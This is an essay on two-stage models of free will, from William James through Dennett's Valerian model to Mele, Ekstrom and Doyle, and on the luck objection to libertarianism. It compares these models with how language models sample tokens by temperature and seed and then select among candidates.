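# Two-stage models of free will and AI systems that generate candidates and then select

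## Free will, luck and the idea of two stages

In a two-stage model of free will, chance helps settle which options come to a person's mind, and the person's reasons then settle which one he or she chooses. Philosophers and scientists have proposed such models for more than a century, mostly hoping to give chance a role in human choice without making the choice itself random. Many artificial intelligence systems now have a similar structure. In a method called best-of-N, a language model writes several answers to one question, using a random draw to pick each piece of text, and a separate program scores the answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

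"Free will" is a disputed term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats it as the traditional name for a significant kind of control over one's actions. Early modern philosophers mostly agreed that this control involves both the freedom to do otherwise than one did and the power to determine one's own actions. They often judged analyses of free will by how well they fit moral responsibility. Critics objected when an analysis counted someone as free whom it would be absurd to praise or blame.

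### The dilemma

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Suppose it is true, and someone decides at noon to tell a lie. The state of the world a thousand years earlier and the laws of nature already guaranteed that lie. The liar had no control over either, so it is hard to see how the decision was up to the liar. If instead the past and the laws leave open whether the person will lie, then nothing that happened before noon settled the matter, and the lie begins to look like something that happened to the liar, as a tremor might.

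Philosophers have argued about free will and determinism since antiquity. The Stoics believed that causes determine every human choice, but the Stoic Chrysippus argued that an action is still "up to you" when it comes about through your own choice and your own view of the options. Epicurus and his followers rejected determinism and supposed that atoms sometimes swerve slightly from their usual paths. Readers have often taken the swerve as an attempt to make room for free will, though scholars dispute this, and no one knows in detail how it was meant to work.

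Chrysippus's position is an early form of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Later compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes argued that the opposite of freedom is external constraint. On their analysis, "the liar could have told the truth" means that the liar would have told the truth if he or she had wanted to. That can be true in a deterministic world. Critics such as Thomas Reid and Immanuel Kant replied that this isn't enough, because a free person must also have been able to *want* or *will* something else.

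Libertarianism is the view that we have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. (It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name.) A libertarian avoids the first half of the dilemma but must still answer the second, by explaining how an undetermined choice can be the chooser's own doing.

### Two worlds that part at the moment of choice

The luck objection, a sharper form of that question, is that if nothing about the agent settles which choice is made, then the difference between the choices is luck and the agent is not responsible for it. *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism* (Steward, 2009) starts from a much-discussed version by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which compares two possible worlds. An agent called Joe decides at a certain moment to do something. The libertarian believes that Joe could have decided otherwise at that very moment.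 On this view, there is another possible world, with the same laws of nature and exactly the same past, in which Joe decides at that moment not to do it. The two worlds are identical until the decision, and so are Joe's character, abilities and state of mind. Nothing about Joe accounts for the difference between the decisions, so it seems to be "just a matter of luck" which one he makes.

Steward gives the example of Joe, who is deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, he hates his own bedsit, her flat is nicer and closer to his work, the move would save money, and he can think of no reason against it. He decides to move in. If the decision was open in the libertarian's sense, Joe might have decided against moving at the last instant, with no new thought and no change of mood. Steward finds it hard to see such an event as Joe's choice. It looks more like interference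 by something alien in his head, and it is puzzling why anyone would think freedom requires the possibility of such interference.

Joe's case is easy because all his reasons favor the same choice. Kearns and Mele (2014), in *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, discuss a harder one. Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, in a town where people bet on whether the toss will be on time. A gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges it best to keep his word and tries as hard as he can to talk himself into it, but at noon he decides to cheat. In another world with the same past and the same laws, the same effort succeeds. Kearns and Mele compare Bob with a machine that produces an undetermined number every five minutes. At noon it produced 31, which was one possible continuation of the past and the one that happened. The same description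 fits Bob's decision. The worry is that Bob's control over what he decides may be too much like the machine's control over its number.

Kearns and Mele compare this to asking a believer why God permits suffering, which is a request for an explanation and might have a good answer. They complain that other philosophers have misread it as a proof that libertarianism is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes one way a libertarian might resist the claim that nothing about the agent accounts for the difference. Agents have reasons on both sides, and whichever reasons win out raised the probability of the choice they favoured. Steward tests this reply on a medical case from Paul Humphreys. Untreated bubonic plague kills between 50% and 90% of patients, and the antibiotic tetracycline cuts the risk to between 5% and 10%.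 Alice takes the drug and lives. The drug explains why she survived rather than died, even though it didn't guarantee her survival. Steward accepts this but holds that it was still partly luck that Alice was not among the few whom the drug fails to save. That seems right, because a cause that shifts the odds explains why they were good but leaves open why the good outcome then occurred.

Steward also proposes a fair standard for the dispute. The chance that libertarians require should not leave people with less control than they would have had without it. Some luck enters into everything anyone does, if only because a person's brain might have failed a second earlier, so it would be unreasonable to demand an account of free will with no luck in it.

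### Chance first, then choice

If chance at the moment of decision is the problem, an obvious response is to move it elsewhere. One much-cited origin of this idea is "The Dilemma of Determinism", a lecture that the American philosopher and psychologist William James gave to Harvard divinity students in 1884. James wanted to make the word "chance" less alarming. He used it to mean only that nothing else guaranteed an event in advance, so a chance event could still be perfectly sensible. He asked the students to consider his walk home after the lecture, by either Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. Suppose he takes Divinity Avenue, then some power winds the universe back ten minutes and, with everything else the same, he takes Oxford Street. James argued that even a convinced determinist, looking at the two universes from outside, could not tell which was the impossible one.

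This is very nearly Mele's pair of worlds, more than a century early, and James found it reassuring.

Robert Doyle interprets William James as a two-stage theorist. In *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James* (2010), Doyle argues that James was the first to describe a sequence in which chance supplies the alternatives and a choice then "grants consent" to one of them, based on the person's character, values and desires. Doyle also draws on James's other writings. In 1880 James likened new ideas to the variations in Darwin's theory of evolution and described them as accidental products of an unstable brain. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James added that a movement that first happens at random or by reflex leaves an image in the memory, and that the person can later will the movement.

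Bromhall (2018) reads James differently in *An Inchoate Universe*. On this reading, human choice can make an outcome more or less probable, but chance finally determines which possibility becomes actual. The street example also fits poorly with Doyle's reading, because both streets are open to James on both runs and everything up to the choice is the same, so it is the choice that varies. Doyle's case is stronger in the Darwinian passages, where chance operates before the will does.

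*Two-Stage Models for Free Will*, a page on Doyle's Information Philosopher website, traces the two-stage pattern through the mathematician Henri Poincaré and the philosopher Karl Popper. Around 1906, Poincaré described the unconscious mind as producing combinations of ideas, of which only the interesting ones reach awareness. In 1977, Popper compared new ideas to genetic mutations and the mind's rejection of bad ones to natural selection.

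Philosophers who give chance a role in free will mainly place it at one of two points. Deliberative indeterminism is the view that the chance needed for free will lies in deliberation, before the final judgement. For instance, it may be undetermined which of a person's beliefs come to mind during deliberation. Those beliefs can then lead to a judgement, and the judgement to a decision, with no further chance. Dennett's Valerian model has this structure, as does a view that Mele has developed.

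A centred account is a libertarian account that places the chance in the choice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Elena, who sees fairly strong reasons for one option and weaker reasons for another. Her reasons cause her to decide on the first, but until she does, there is a real chance that she will decide on the second instead. Kane's account of self-forming actions is the best known of this type.

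Suppose, as the deliberative view allows, that chance settles only whether Joe remembers a miserable holiday with his girlfriend as he deliberates. In one world he remembers it and judges it wiser to wait, and in another he doesn't and moves in. The two worlds part before the decision, so a difference in Joe's thoughts explains the difference in what he does. On a centred account, he may have exactly the same thoughts in both worlds, and the luck objection applies at full strength. But the deliberative view also has a problem, because Joe did not choose whether the memory would come, and once his thoughts were in place, he may have been unable to decide differently.

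### How a language model draws its next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, the model takes the text so far, computes a probability for each token that might come next, adds one token to the text, and starts again. The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, which a function named softmax converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

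$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T = 1$, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, the model's learned probabilities stand as they are. Above 1 they flatten, and unlikely tokens get more of a chance. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the top token, and always taking that token is known as greedy decoding. Take four possible tokens with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the toy case in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to about 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53. Raising it to 2 gives about 0.16, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.33.

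The model then draws a token at random. One simple method is to lay the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point on it. At temperature 1, a point at 0.55 falls in the third token's stretch, which runs from 0.30 to 0.60, so the model writes the third token. Mele has used a similar picture for human beings, with decisions in place of tokens. In *Decision Making*, an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Mele imagines a walker at a fork in a path with a tiny roulette wheel in the brain. Of its thousand slots, two hundred stand for deciding to go left, two hundred for deciding to go right, five hundred for thinking a little longer, and the rest for things like turning back. The walker's beliefs, desires and habits fix how many slots each outcome gets, and the slot where the ball lands determines what the walker does.

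The random-looking numbers in a computer normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed arithmetical procedure that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed reproduces the same sequence of draws, so two copies of a model with the same input, settings and seed can write the same text, token for token. *EigenAI* (2026) tested this on two separate machines with the same type of graphics chip, using a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, and found an exact match across all 10,000 runs. Outputs are harder to reproduce in everyday use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the deliberate randomness of sampling from variation that comes from the computing system and persists even at temperature 0. Users also often cannot control the draw. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 models that reject or ignore a requested temperature and a further 25 that accept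 no seed. But the seed may already have fixed a draw that looks random to the user, and a pseudorandom generator can work even if determinism is true.

Comparing these AI systems with the philosophers' models raises two questions. The first is whether systems that sample several candidates and then pick one have the structure that two-stage theorists describe, or only resemble it in outline. The second is whether that structure, wherever it occurs, answers the objection that undetermined choices are a matter of luck.

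## Dennett's Valerian model

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known modern two-stage model, though he was a compatibilist and thought free will did not require it. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (Dennett, 1978), a chapter of the book *Brainstorms*, he built the model to see how much of what libertarians ask for he could supply. He admitted that nobody had yet devised a problem-free compatibilism that kept the traditional flavour of responsibility. Doyle, in the Information Philosopher's *Daniel Dennett's Compatibilism*, judges that Dennett made the case for two stages better than any libertarian had at the time.

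Dennett built on the work of the philosopher David Wiggins, who had found a flaw in the standard argument against libertarianism. The argument assumes that every event is either causally determined or random, and adds that nobody is responsible for a random action. But logic guarantees only that every event is either causally determined or *not* causally determined. "Random" also suggests pointlessness, and whether undetermined actions must be pointless is the question in dispute. Wiggins thought that undetermined actions might still form patterns that make sense in the everyday terms of beliefs, desires and reasons. He drew on Bertrand Russell's speculation that intelligence might make improbable things happen without breaking any law of physics. Russell compared this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who sorts fast particles from slow ones by opening and closing a trap door. Wiggins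 said little about how this could work in a person, and Dennett tried to explain it.

### The answer box and the soup cans

Dennett begins with two cases that he expects readers to find disappointing. One is the answer box, an imaginary gadget with Yes and No buttons and Yes and No pedals. Its screen tells the user to answer with either the buttons or the pedals. A radium randomizer chooses between these two messages once a minute, and nothing determines its choice in advance. An experimenter asks ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim, and offers a large reward for following the instructions and a bonus for answering every question correctly.

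Two people now try to predict what the subject will do. Suppose the subject is a deterministic system and one of the two is a physicist who knows its exact state and all the relevant laws. The physicist still can't predict which messages the screen will show. Ten questions with two possible messages each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of hand and foot movements, and the physicist can say only which sequence of movements would follow each sequence of messages. The other person, whom Dennett calls the intentionalist, predicts from what people believe and want. The intentionalist sees that the answer is Yes to the odd-numbered questions and No to the even-numbered ones, and predicts unconditionally that the subject will give those answers.

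Dennett calls this a cheap trick. The intentionalist can't predict whether the person will use a finger or a foot any better than the physicist can, and the physicist's long conditional forecast amounts to the same ten answers. Still, the case shows that chance can make a person's movements unpredictable while her *actions*, which are what we usually care about, remain entirely predictable. No libertarian would want this kind of chance, because all of it is in the box rather than in the person.

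Dennett moves the randomizer inside the agent. A shopper wants a can of Campbell's tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans, all about equally near. This is the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which dies halfway between food and water because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the shopper's nervous system breaks such ties by pure chance, before she gives them any thought. The chance is now inside her, but it settles something she doesn't care about. Dennett asks what good it is to be free to choose this can but not free to choose between buying it and stealing it.

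Such ties may be very common below the level of awareness, in the exact timing and style of everything we do. Dennett's example is Richard Nixon's resignation. In the summer of 1974, people could predict with growing confidence that Nixon would resign, and eventually that he would do it within the hour and in front of television cameras. They couldn't predict whether he would mumble or attack his critics, but those details made no difference to most further predictions, since Gerald Ford would succeed him either way.

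Dennett concludes that A. J. Ayer and R. E. Hobart, who had argued that free will requires determinism, must be wrong, because human behaviour can involve large-scale chance and still be intelligible. But in both of his cases chance leaves the step from reasons to decision unchanged, and a follower of Hobart could reply that this was the step that had to be deterministic. Dennett himself says that he has made the chance harmless by putting it in an irrelevant place. Libertarians want chance to operate before the decision, and a murderer whose decision to kill was fixed gains no freedom if chance shapes the path of the blow.

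### "It takes two to invent anything"

Dennett described his model using a remark by the French poet Paul Valéry: "It takes two to invent anything." According to Valéry, one makes up combinations, and the other recognizes which of them matter to him and chooses. He added that what we call genius lies much less in the first one's work than in the second one's readiness to see the value of what he is given.

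Dennett found the remark in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. The literary scholar Jean-Pierre Bertrand traces its earlier history in a chapter of Berranger's *Évolutions/Révolutions des valeurs critiques (1860-1940)* (2015). Valéry published it in the *Nouvelle Revue Française*, in an essay on the difficulty of defining simulation. Before his book appeared, Hadamard quoted it at a Paris conference on invention as the equivalent of Poincaré's view of the unconscious. In Poincaré's account, a feeling for beauty selects the useful combinations because they are the most beautiful. Valéry credited the chooser for his own reasons. Bertrand quotes him as saying that the idea of the genius as a fountain fed by the universe repelled him, and that he preferred deliberate work on a definite problem.

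The usual name for Dennett's model comes from this remark, as Doyle explains in the Information Philosopher's *What If?* Elsewhere in *Brainstorms*, Dennett draws an older pair of names for the two roles from St Augustine, who noted that the Latin *cogito* ("I think") means to shake together and *intelligo* ("I understand") means to select among.

### Jones and consideration G

Important decisions usually come with a deadline. Dennett points out that even when some procedure would guarantee the best answer, people rarely have the time or energy to carry it out. Instead they settle for something good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. They think about the problem in a more or less directed way, hope for inspiration, and at some point stop and act.

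Jones is finishing a dissertation on Aristotle and has a week to choose between assistant professorships at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Considerations A to F occur to her, including the salaries, students, colleagues, teaching loads and locations, and she picks Swarthmore based on them. She knows she could think for longer, but she is no more obsessive than the rest of us, so she calls to accept. Then consideration G occurs to her, and she thinks she would certainly have chosen Chicago if she had thought of it earlier.

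Suppose that nothing determined whether G would occur to her in time. Someone who knew all her settled beliefs, preferences and desires could predict only that she would choose Swarthmore if she considered just A to F, and Chicago if she also considered G. Either choice would make sense afterwards, because A to F give a rational argument for Swarthmore and A to G give one for Chicago. Further considerations H, I or J might favor Swarthmore again, or going on welfare.

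Dennett's model starts with what he calls a consideration-generator. When someone has a serious choice to make, it brings one consideration after another to mind, and which ones it brings is at least partly a matter of chance. The agent rejects some of them at once as irrelevant, consciously or not. Those that seem to have more than a negligible bearing on the decision enter a process of reasoning, and if the agent is on the whole reasonable, they can be used to predict and explain the final decision. Dennett allows that some considerations may be certain to come up.

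One can write Jones's reasoning as a function $f$ from sets of considerations to decisions:

$$f(\{A,B,C,D,E,F\}) = \text{Swarthmore}, \qquad f(\{A,B,C,D,E,F,G\}) = \text{Chicago}.$$

Chance helps settle which set she reasons from. Her values and her judgement are in $f$, and chance doesn't touch them.

The generator produces considerations rather than finished options. Jones had both job offers before she began to think, and chance affected only whether a reason that bore on them occurred to her. This differs from Valéry's account, in which the second man chooses the one he wants from many combinations. Jones keeps all the relevant considerations and weighs them together to reach her decision.

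Given what has occurred to Jones, her reasons favour one of the two jobs, Chicago or Swarthmore, and she takes it. Doyle mistakenly describes her as someone who could choose randomly between them and feel responsible either way, much like the torn agents in Kane's theory.

### Six points in the model's favour

Dennett gives six reasons to favor the model. One is that it captures what Russell was after, because intelligence makes the difference. Countless tiny undetermined events may happen in a brain, and an intelligent procedure for selecting and assessing considerations settles which of them become causes of what the person does.

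Dennett also argues, by elimination, that the model puts chance in the right place for a libertarian, "if there is a right place at all". Chance in carrying out a decision is irrelevant, as in the soup can example. A random choice between the best course of action and some other, made after deliberation had ended, would be worse than useless, and Dennett thinks it insane to hope for one. He adds that when people say they could have done otherwise, they can't plausibly mean that they could have done so with exactly the convictions and desires they had at the end of their deliberation. That leaves the period before the final assessment. Kane rejects this step and puts chance at the end of deliberation, where Dennett rules it out.

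Dennett's third reason for recommending the model has little to do with free will. A creature that considered all its beliefs and preferences before acting would never act, so a partly random process that generates and tests considerations may be good biological engineering. Dennett presents this as a guess about how evolution might have built us, and he gives no evidence from psychology or neuroscience.

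His fourth point answers critics who had long asked why we should bring children up to be good if upbringing doesn't determine their moral decisions. Dennett replies that education can "adjust the boundaries and probabilities of the generator" without making it deterministic. For example, two people might each find a wallet. One grew up in a family that talked about how it feels to lose things, and she thinks of the owner's distress, say, nineteen times in twenty. The other thinks of it one time in five. Neither upbringing determines what they do, but the first makes returning the wallet much more likely. Education that moved the boundaries would go further and keep certain thoughts from coming up at all. Dennett says discussion and persuasion among adults can work in the same way.

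This only partly answers the worry that nobody chooses which thoughts will arrive. People can make better thoughts more likely over time through the company they keep and the arguments they listen to, but parents and teachers set most of a child's odds. The argument explains why moral education is worth the trouble, but leaves open how far the resulting generator is a person's own work.

Dennett thinks the fifth recommendation, which concerns our sense that we author our moral decisions, may be the most important. He says an unreflective compatibilist pictures a decision as a pair of scales, in which nature and nurture put the pros and cons on the pans, gravity determines the result, and the agent is merely the place where this happens. In response, he contrasts doing a long division with constructing a proof in Euclidean geometry. Someone who gets a long division right can take credit for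 it and even some pride, but only in their accuracy. To construct a proof, a pupil has to try out lines and angles, drop the ones that lead nowhere and recognize the value of the one that helps. The result is the pupil's own in a stronger sense, even if thousands of schoolchildren have found the same proof before. Dennett thinks we want to claim our moral decisions, and responsibility for them, in this stronger sense.

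The comparison is good, but it proves less than Dennett wants. He concedes that people claim complete responsibility for many decisions so obvious that no one would claim any creativity in making them. A cashier who returns a dropped purse without a second thought has invented nothing but still deserves full credit. So responsibility in general can't depend on invention. On Dennett's own account, our sense of dignity as moral agents would suffer without it. The model also doesn't entirely get rid of the scales. Once Jones has her considerations, her reasoning might weigh them as mechanically as any balance. The model's improvement is that she helps determine which considerations get weighed.

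The last recommendation gives the agent a further part in the outcome. A large decision involves smaller ones, such as ignoring a line of inquiry or ending deliberation, and Dennett suspects that these often contribute more to our sense of freedom than the final choice. A person who says "That's enough" knows that they could have thought further and that the choice may turn out badly, and accepts responsibility anyway. Jones was in this position when she picked up the phone. She missed G partly through bad luck and partly because she stopped deliberating when she did.

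### The concession

Dennett then admits, with some embarrassment, that he made the generator undetermined for the libertarians' sake, but the indeterminacy seems to add nothing to the model. The confusion again comes from the word "random." A programmer who asks for random numbers needs a sequence with no pattern that someone could use to predict the rest from the part already seen, and a deterministic pseudorandom generator can provide one. Dennett finds the model just as plausible and useful if the thoughts that come to Jones depend on something arbitrary but deterministic, like the position of the planets or what she had for breakfast. He adds that even a complete map of deliberation in the brain would give no clear test of whether our own generator is deterministic.

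The nineteenth-century writer Paul Souriau, whom Bertrand discusses as a forerunner of Poincaré and Valéry, had already described chance in invention as deterministic. He held that chance is the true principle of invention, and explained that by "chance" he meant the determinism of natural causes.

Five of the six recommendations still apply almost unchanged if the generator is deterministic. Intelligence still determines which small causes will matter, rough-and-ready search still saves time, upbringing still affects what is likely to come to mind, the proof is still the pupil's own, and Jones still decides when to stop. Only the second recommendation, which was addressed to libertarians in particular, fails, because there is no longer any indeterminism to put in the right place.

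Dennett still held this view in 2002, when he and Christopher Taylor compared a deterministic universe to a computer playing chess, in an article quoted in the Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*. A program that consults a pseudorandom generator at its choice points will play a varied series of games, but if the computer is restarted from cold, it will play exactly the same series again. Doyle objects that a program connected to a source of quantum randomness, such as a Geiger counter, would not repeat itself. He raised the point again in the Information Philosopher's *Free Will Questions* (2018), written for a debate at MIT, where he asked Dennett whether he was happy with the resulting determinism.

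Doyle is right about the Geiger counter, and the example shows exactly what a libertarian would lose if the generator were deterministic. Such a generator produces different candidates from one occasion to the next, but it would produce the same ones if the same occasion happened again, as in James's fantasy of a power that winds the universe back ten minutes.

Does that loss matter? Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, argue that an exact rerun is the wrong test of what someone could have done. They take an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it, with conditions precisely as they were. Taylor and Dennett analyse "could have" with a formula,

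$$\Diamond_X\,\varphi,$$

which is true if the sentence $\varphi$ holds in at least one world in a chosen set $X$ of possible worlds. Everything then depends on the choice of $X$. If it is too wide, it takes in worlds where Austin has had years of expensive lessons, and a hopeless golfer comes out as able to hole the putt. But they see no good reason to make it so narrow that it includes only worlds identical to ours in the moments before the putt.

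To apply the formula to Jones, let $\varphi$ be "Jones accepts the job at Chicago". If $X$ includes worlds with slightly different pasts, such as ones in which she ate a different breakfast, then in some of them G comes to mind and she goes to Chicago, whichever kind of generator she has. If $X$ includes only worlds with our laws and exactly our past up to the start of her deliberation, then $\varphi$ holds in one of them only if the generator is undetermined. If the worlds also match ours up to the end of her deliberation, when A to F have occurred to her and G has not, then she chooses Swarthmore in all of them with either generator, provided that her reasoning settles the matter. So real chance makes it possible, when Jones starts deliberating, that she will choose Chicago, but this is no longer possible by the time she decides.

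Dennett once challenged Doyle to say why quantum chance should be better than a computer's pseudorandomness. The Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* (2010) gives Doyle's answers, one of which concerns secret codes. Dennett agrees that quantum randomness is better for encrypting messages, because a clever eavesdropper might work out the algorithm behind a pseudorandom sequence and read the messages. In principle, someone could do the same to a mind that ran on such an algorithm. But codes need this protection because people try to break them. Nobody is trying to decode Jones, and a perfect forecast of her choice, if kept secret, would not change how she made it.

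Another answer concerns thought experiments called Frankfurt cases. Suppose a hidden controller wants Jones to choose Swarthmore and will step in if she is about to choose Chicago. She chooses Swarthmore unprompted, so the controller does nothing. Compatibilists use such cases to argue that a person can be responsible without having had an alternative. Doyle, following Kane, replies that if real chance plays a part, the controller can't know what Jones will choose until she has chosen. This reply is fair when the chance comes at the moment of choice, but in the Valerian model it comes earlier. A controller could therefore wait until the generator had finished, notice that G had come up, and intervene before Jones reached her conclusion.

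Doyle's broadest claim is that real chance brings something new into the world. He holds that the early universe did not contain enough information to fix what exists now, and that quantum events add information. This claim comes closest to what libertarians care about. If the generator is deterministic, the state of the world long before Jones's birth already guaranteed the phone call to Swarthmore. An undetermined generator removes that guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Mele's term "ultimate control" for what she would gain, which an agent has only if nothing external to the agent was ever sufficient to cause the decision. The gain is purely negative, because she would have no more say over a quantum event that kept G from her than over the position of the planets, and she would still weigh the same considerations with the same care.

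Dennett doubted that his model did much to relieve what Wiggins had called the "cosmic unfairness" of determinism. The thought of a single unbranching history can inspire terror or despair, he wrote, and perhaps only a flat denial of determinism would help. Such a denial might also be the only way to make sense of the idea that we create our lives over time, by following a path through branching possibilities that our earlier decisions opened up. He left that question for another investigation. He was less accommodating in *Natural Freedom*, a later reply to critics of his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves*, where he granted that one can define kinds of free will that determinism rules out, but asked whether they matter.

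Libertarians largely ignored Dennett's offer, according to Doyle. Kane told a meeting in Barcelona in 2010 that he had thought of the same model independently and had not published it. He wanted "something more", because in this model the agent's character and values determine the decision once the alternatives have been generated.

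## Mele's modest libertarianism and similar views

Few libertarians accepted Dennett's proposal, but Alfred Mele developed the idea in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Mele began with a person of ideal self-control, who never acts against their better judgement. He argued that even this person might lack autonomy, his word for free will, and asked what else they would need. He gave one answer for compatibilists and another for libertarians, and called the second "modest libertarianism".

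Mele did not endorse modest libertarianism. The Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism*, which quotes his books at length, shows that he is agnostic about whether free will is compatible with determinism. He argued only that it is more credible that people are free and responsible, on one of his two accounts or the other, than that nobody ever is. Other philosophers have since used the name more broadly. Haji (2022), in *Libertarianism and Luck*, applies it to theories, including Kane's, in which a person's reasons cause a free choice without guaranteeing it. Mele's 1995 account, by contrast, excludes chance from the choice itself.

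### Which thoughts may depend on chance

Mele asked where chance would most help a libertarian. Chance outside the person does not help, because every step inside the person could still be deterministic. Chance that makes a muscle twitch is inside the person but has nothing to do with choosing. If chance comes between a person's judgement and the decision, the luck objection applies. Mele therefore placed chance in the deliberation that leads up to the judgement.

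Suppose Nora discovers that a colleague has been padding his expenses, and she must decide by evening whether to report him. Some of her beliefs bear directly on the question, such as that the claims were false and that the firm has a rule about them. Others bear on it only indirectly, such as her belief that a manager years ago let her quietly repay some money she had claimed by mistake. It is a matter of chance whether she remembers this today. If she does, she will judge it best to speak to the colleague first; otherwise, she will judge it best to report him. Either judgement may then determine her decision, and her decision may determine her action.

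Mele says modest libertarians both need and fear chance inside the agent. He limits it in two ways. First, it affects only beliefs whose arrival the person would not control even if determinism were true. Second, he describes a kind of deliberator whose directly relevant beliefs and desires are certain to come to mind, so chance affects only indirectly relevant ones. A few such open possibilities are enough to allow more than one outcome.

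An example in a review of Randolph Clarke's book *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows why. You want to save an injured child by phoning for an ambulance, but someone has put a device in your brain that has a 50% chance of making you decide against it. If you do call, your decision is partly a matter of luck. If the device instead had a 50% chance of making you forget that you own a phone, your decision would follow from your thoughts, but the child's life would still depend on luck. Mele's careful deliberator avoids this problem because such a relevant belief could not fail to come to mind.

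But the limit can't be very tight. If the chancy thoughts never changed anyone's judgement, each deliberation would have only one possible result, and the account would give libertarians nothing. Mele needs thoughts that are marginal enough for a careful person to miss but important enough to change the decision. Nora's memory is one such thought, and it determines what happens to her colleague.

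Summaries of the account disagree about the step from judgement to action. According to Cyr's *Taking Hobart Seriously*, a modest libertarian holds that the immediate causes of a free action must determine it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele allows this but does not require it. The encyclopedia's reading fits his 1995 statement that treating the later steps "in a compatibilist way" did not mean treating them as deterministic, though chance in those steps would be of no use to a libertarian.

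### One kind of control kept, another gained

Mele's case for the account depends on a distinction between two kinds of control. An agent has proximal control over behaviour when the agent's own states cause it fairly directly. Nora has it when her judgement leads her to decide to report her colleague and that decision leads her to write the email. She could have it even in a deterministic world. Mele rejects the claim, made by some incompatibilists, that nobody would control anything in such a world.

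An agent has ultimate control over a decision only if nothing external to the agent was ever sufficient to cause that decision. An undetermined generator would give Dennett's Jones this control. Nora can't have it in a deterministic world, but she can if chance affects whether she remembers the manager's kindness.

Mele argues that his account provides the second kind of control without reducing the first. What we do after careful thought depends partly on what comes to mind, and even in a deterministic world some thoughts would come to mind without our control. So if chance affects only whether thoughts of that kind occur, we have no less proximal control than we would under determinism. If different thoughts would have led to different judgements, nothing outside us guaranteed the decision in advance.

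It is hard to deny that luck can tip a decision even in a deterministic world. In *Libertarianism, Compatibilism, and Luck*, Mele (2015) cites a study in which the psychologist Robert Baron tested whether people in a shopping mall would pick up a stranger's dropped pen or give change for a dollar. They were significantly more likely to help where the air smelled of things like baking cookies or roasting coffee. None of them took the smell as a reason to help. Mele imagines a deterministic world in which a slightly stronger wind carries the smell of food to someone deciding whether to cheat, and the small lift in his mood keeps him honest.

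He also stresses that a thought is only an input. If the memory comes to Nora, she can reflect that her own false claim was a mistake and her colleague's was not, and give the memory no weight. She can also keep thinking, which makes other relevant considerations more likely to occur to her. If a given thought has a 30% chance of occurring to her in any hour, independently of the other hours, it has a $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$ chance of occurring to her within four hours. Mele says people can sometimes counteract bad luck in this way.

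This protects her better against misleading thoughts than against missing ones, because she can examine only the thoughts that have occurred to her. She has no indication that a missing thought is worth waiting another hour for.

Mele admits that the account also depends on an uncertain assumption about how brains work. Even if physics is indeterministic at the smallest scale, he notes, the effects may cancel out in anything as hot, wet and massive as a neuron. Nora would then have proximal control but not ultimate control, and she wouldn't notice any difference.

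### Ekstrom on preferences

In 2000 Laura Ekstrom published a similar account based on preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defined a preference as a desire that a person forms by critical evaluation, guided by their conception of the good. A craving for a cigarette would not count, but a considered desire to give up smoking could. Ekstrom held that forming a preference is an action, and she required chance only at that step. The considerations in the evaluation must cause the preference without guaranteeing it, and nobody may coerce the person. The preference can then determine the decision and everything that follows from it.

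Ekstrom combined this with the view that an agent consists of her preferences, the beliefs she holds on reflection, and the faculty that forms both. If a preference for leniency determines what Nora does, then part of Nora determines it. Nora could also have prevented it by not forming the preference. Ekstrom concluded that the decision is up to Nora.

Ekstrom places chance later than Mele does. In Mele's account, chance affects which considerations Nora has in mind, and her judgement can follow from them without further chance. In Ekstrom's, Nora could have exactly the same considerations in mind in two worlds and form a preference for leniency in only one of them. This gives Nora an active role at the point where the future is open. But it also brings back the luck objection, since nothing that went into her evaluation explains why it came out differently in the two worlds. In 2019 Ekstrom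 criticised her earlier account and defended a centred one.

### Doyle's "adequately determined" will

Robert Doyle also defends a two-stage model, in which a person can reject all the possibilities that chance has supplied and wait for others. Doyle (2013), in *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will*, describes the choice as "adequately determined", meaning that a little indeterminism may remain in the second stage but is statistically irrelevant.

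Doyle appeals to the law of large numbers. If someone tosses a million fair coins, the share of heads will usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of one half, although each toss is random. He says that microscopic chance averages out in large objects in the same way, and that this is why the planets follow such regular orbits. He thinks the same holds when a brain evaluates options.

But if chance averages out in the neurons that evaluate options, it should also average out in the neurons that generate them, unless the brain amplifies noise when generating options and suppresses it when evaluating them. That is possible, but the law of large numbers gives no reason to expect it.

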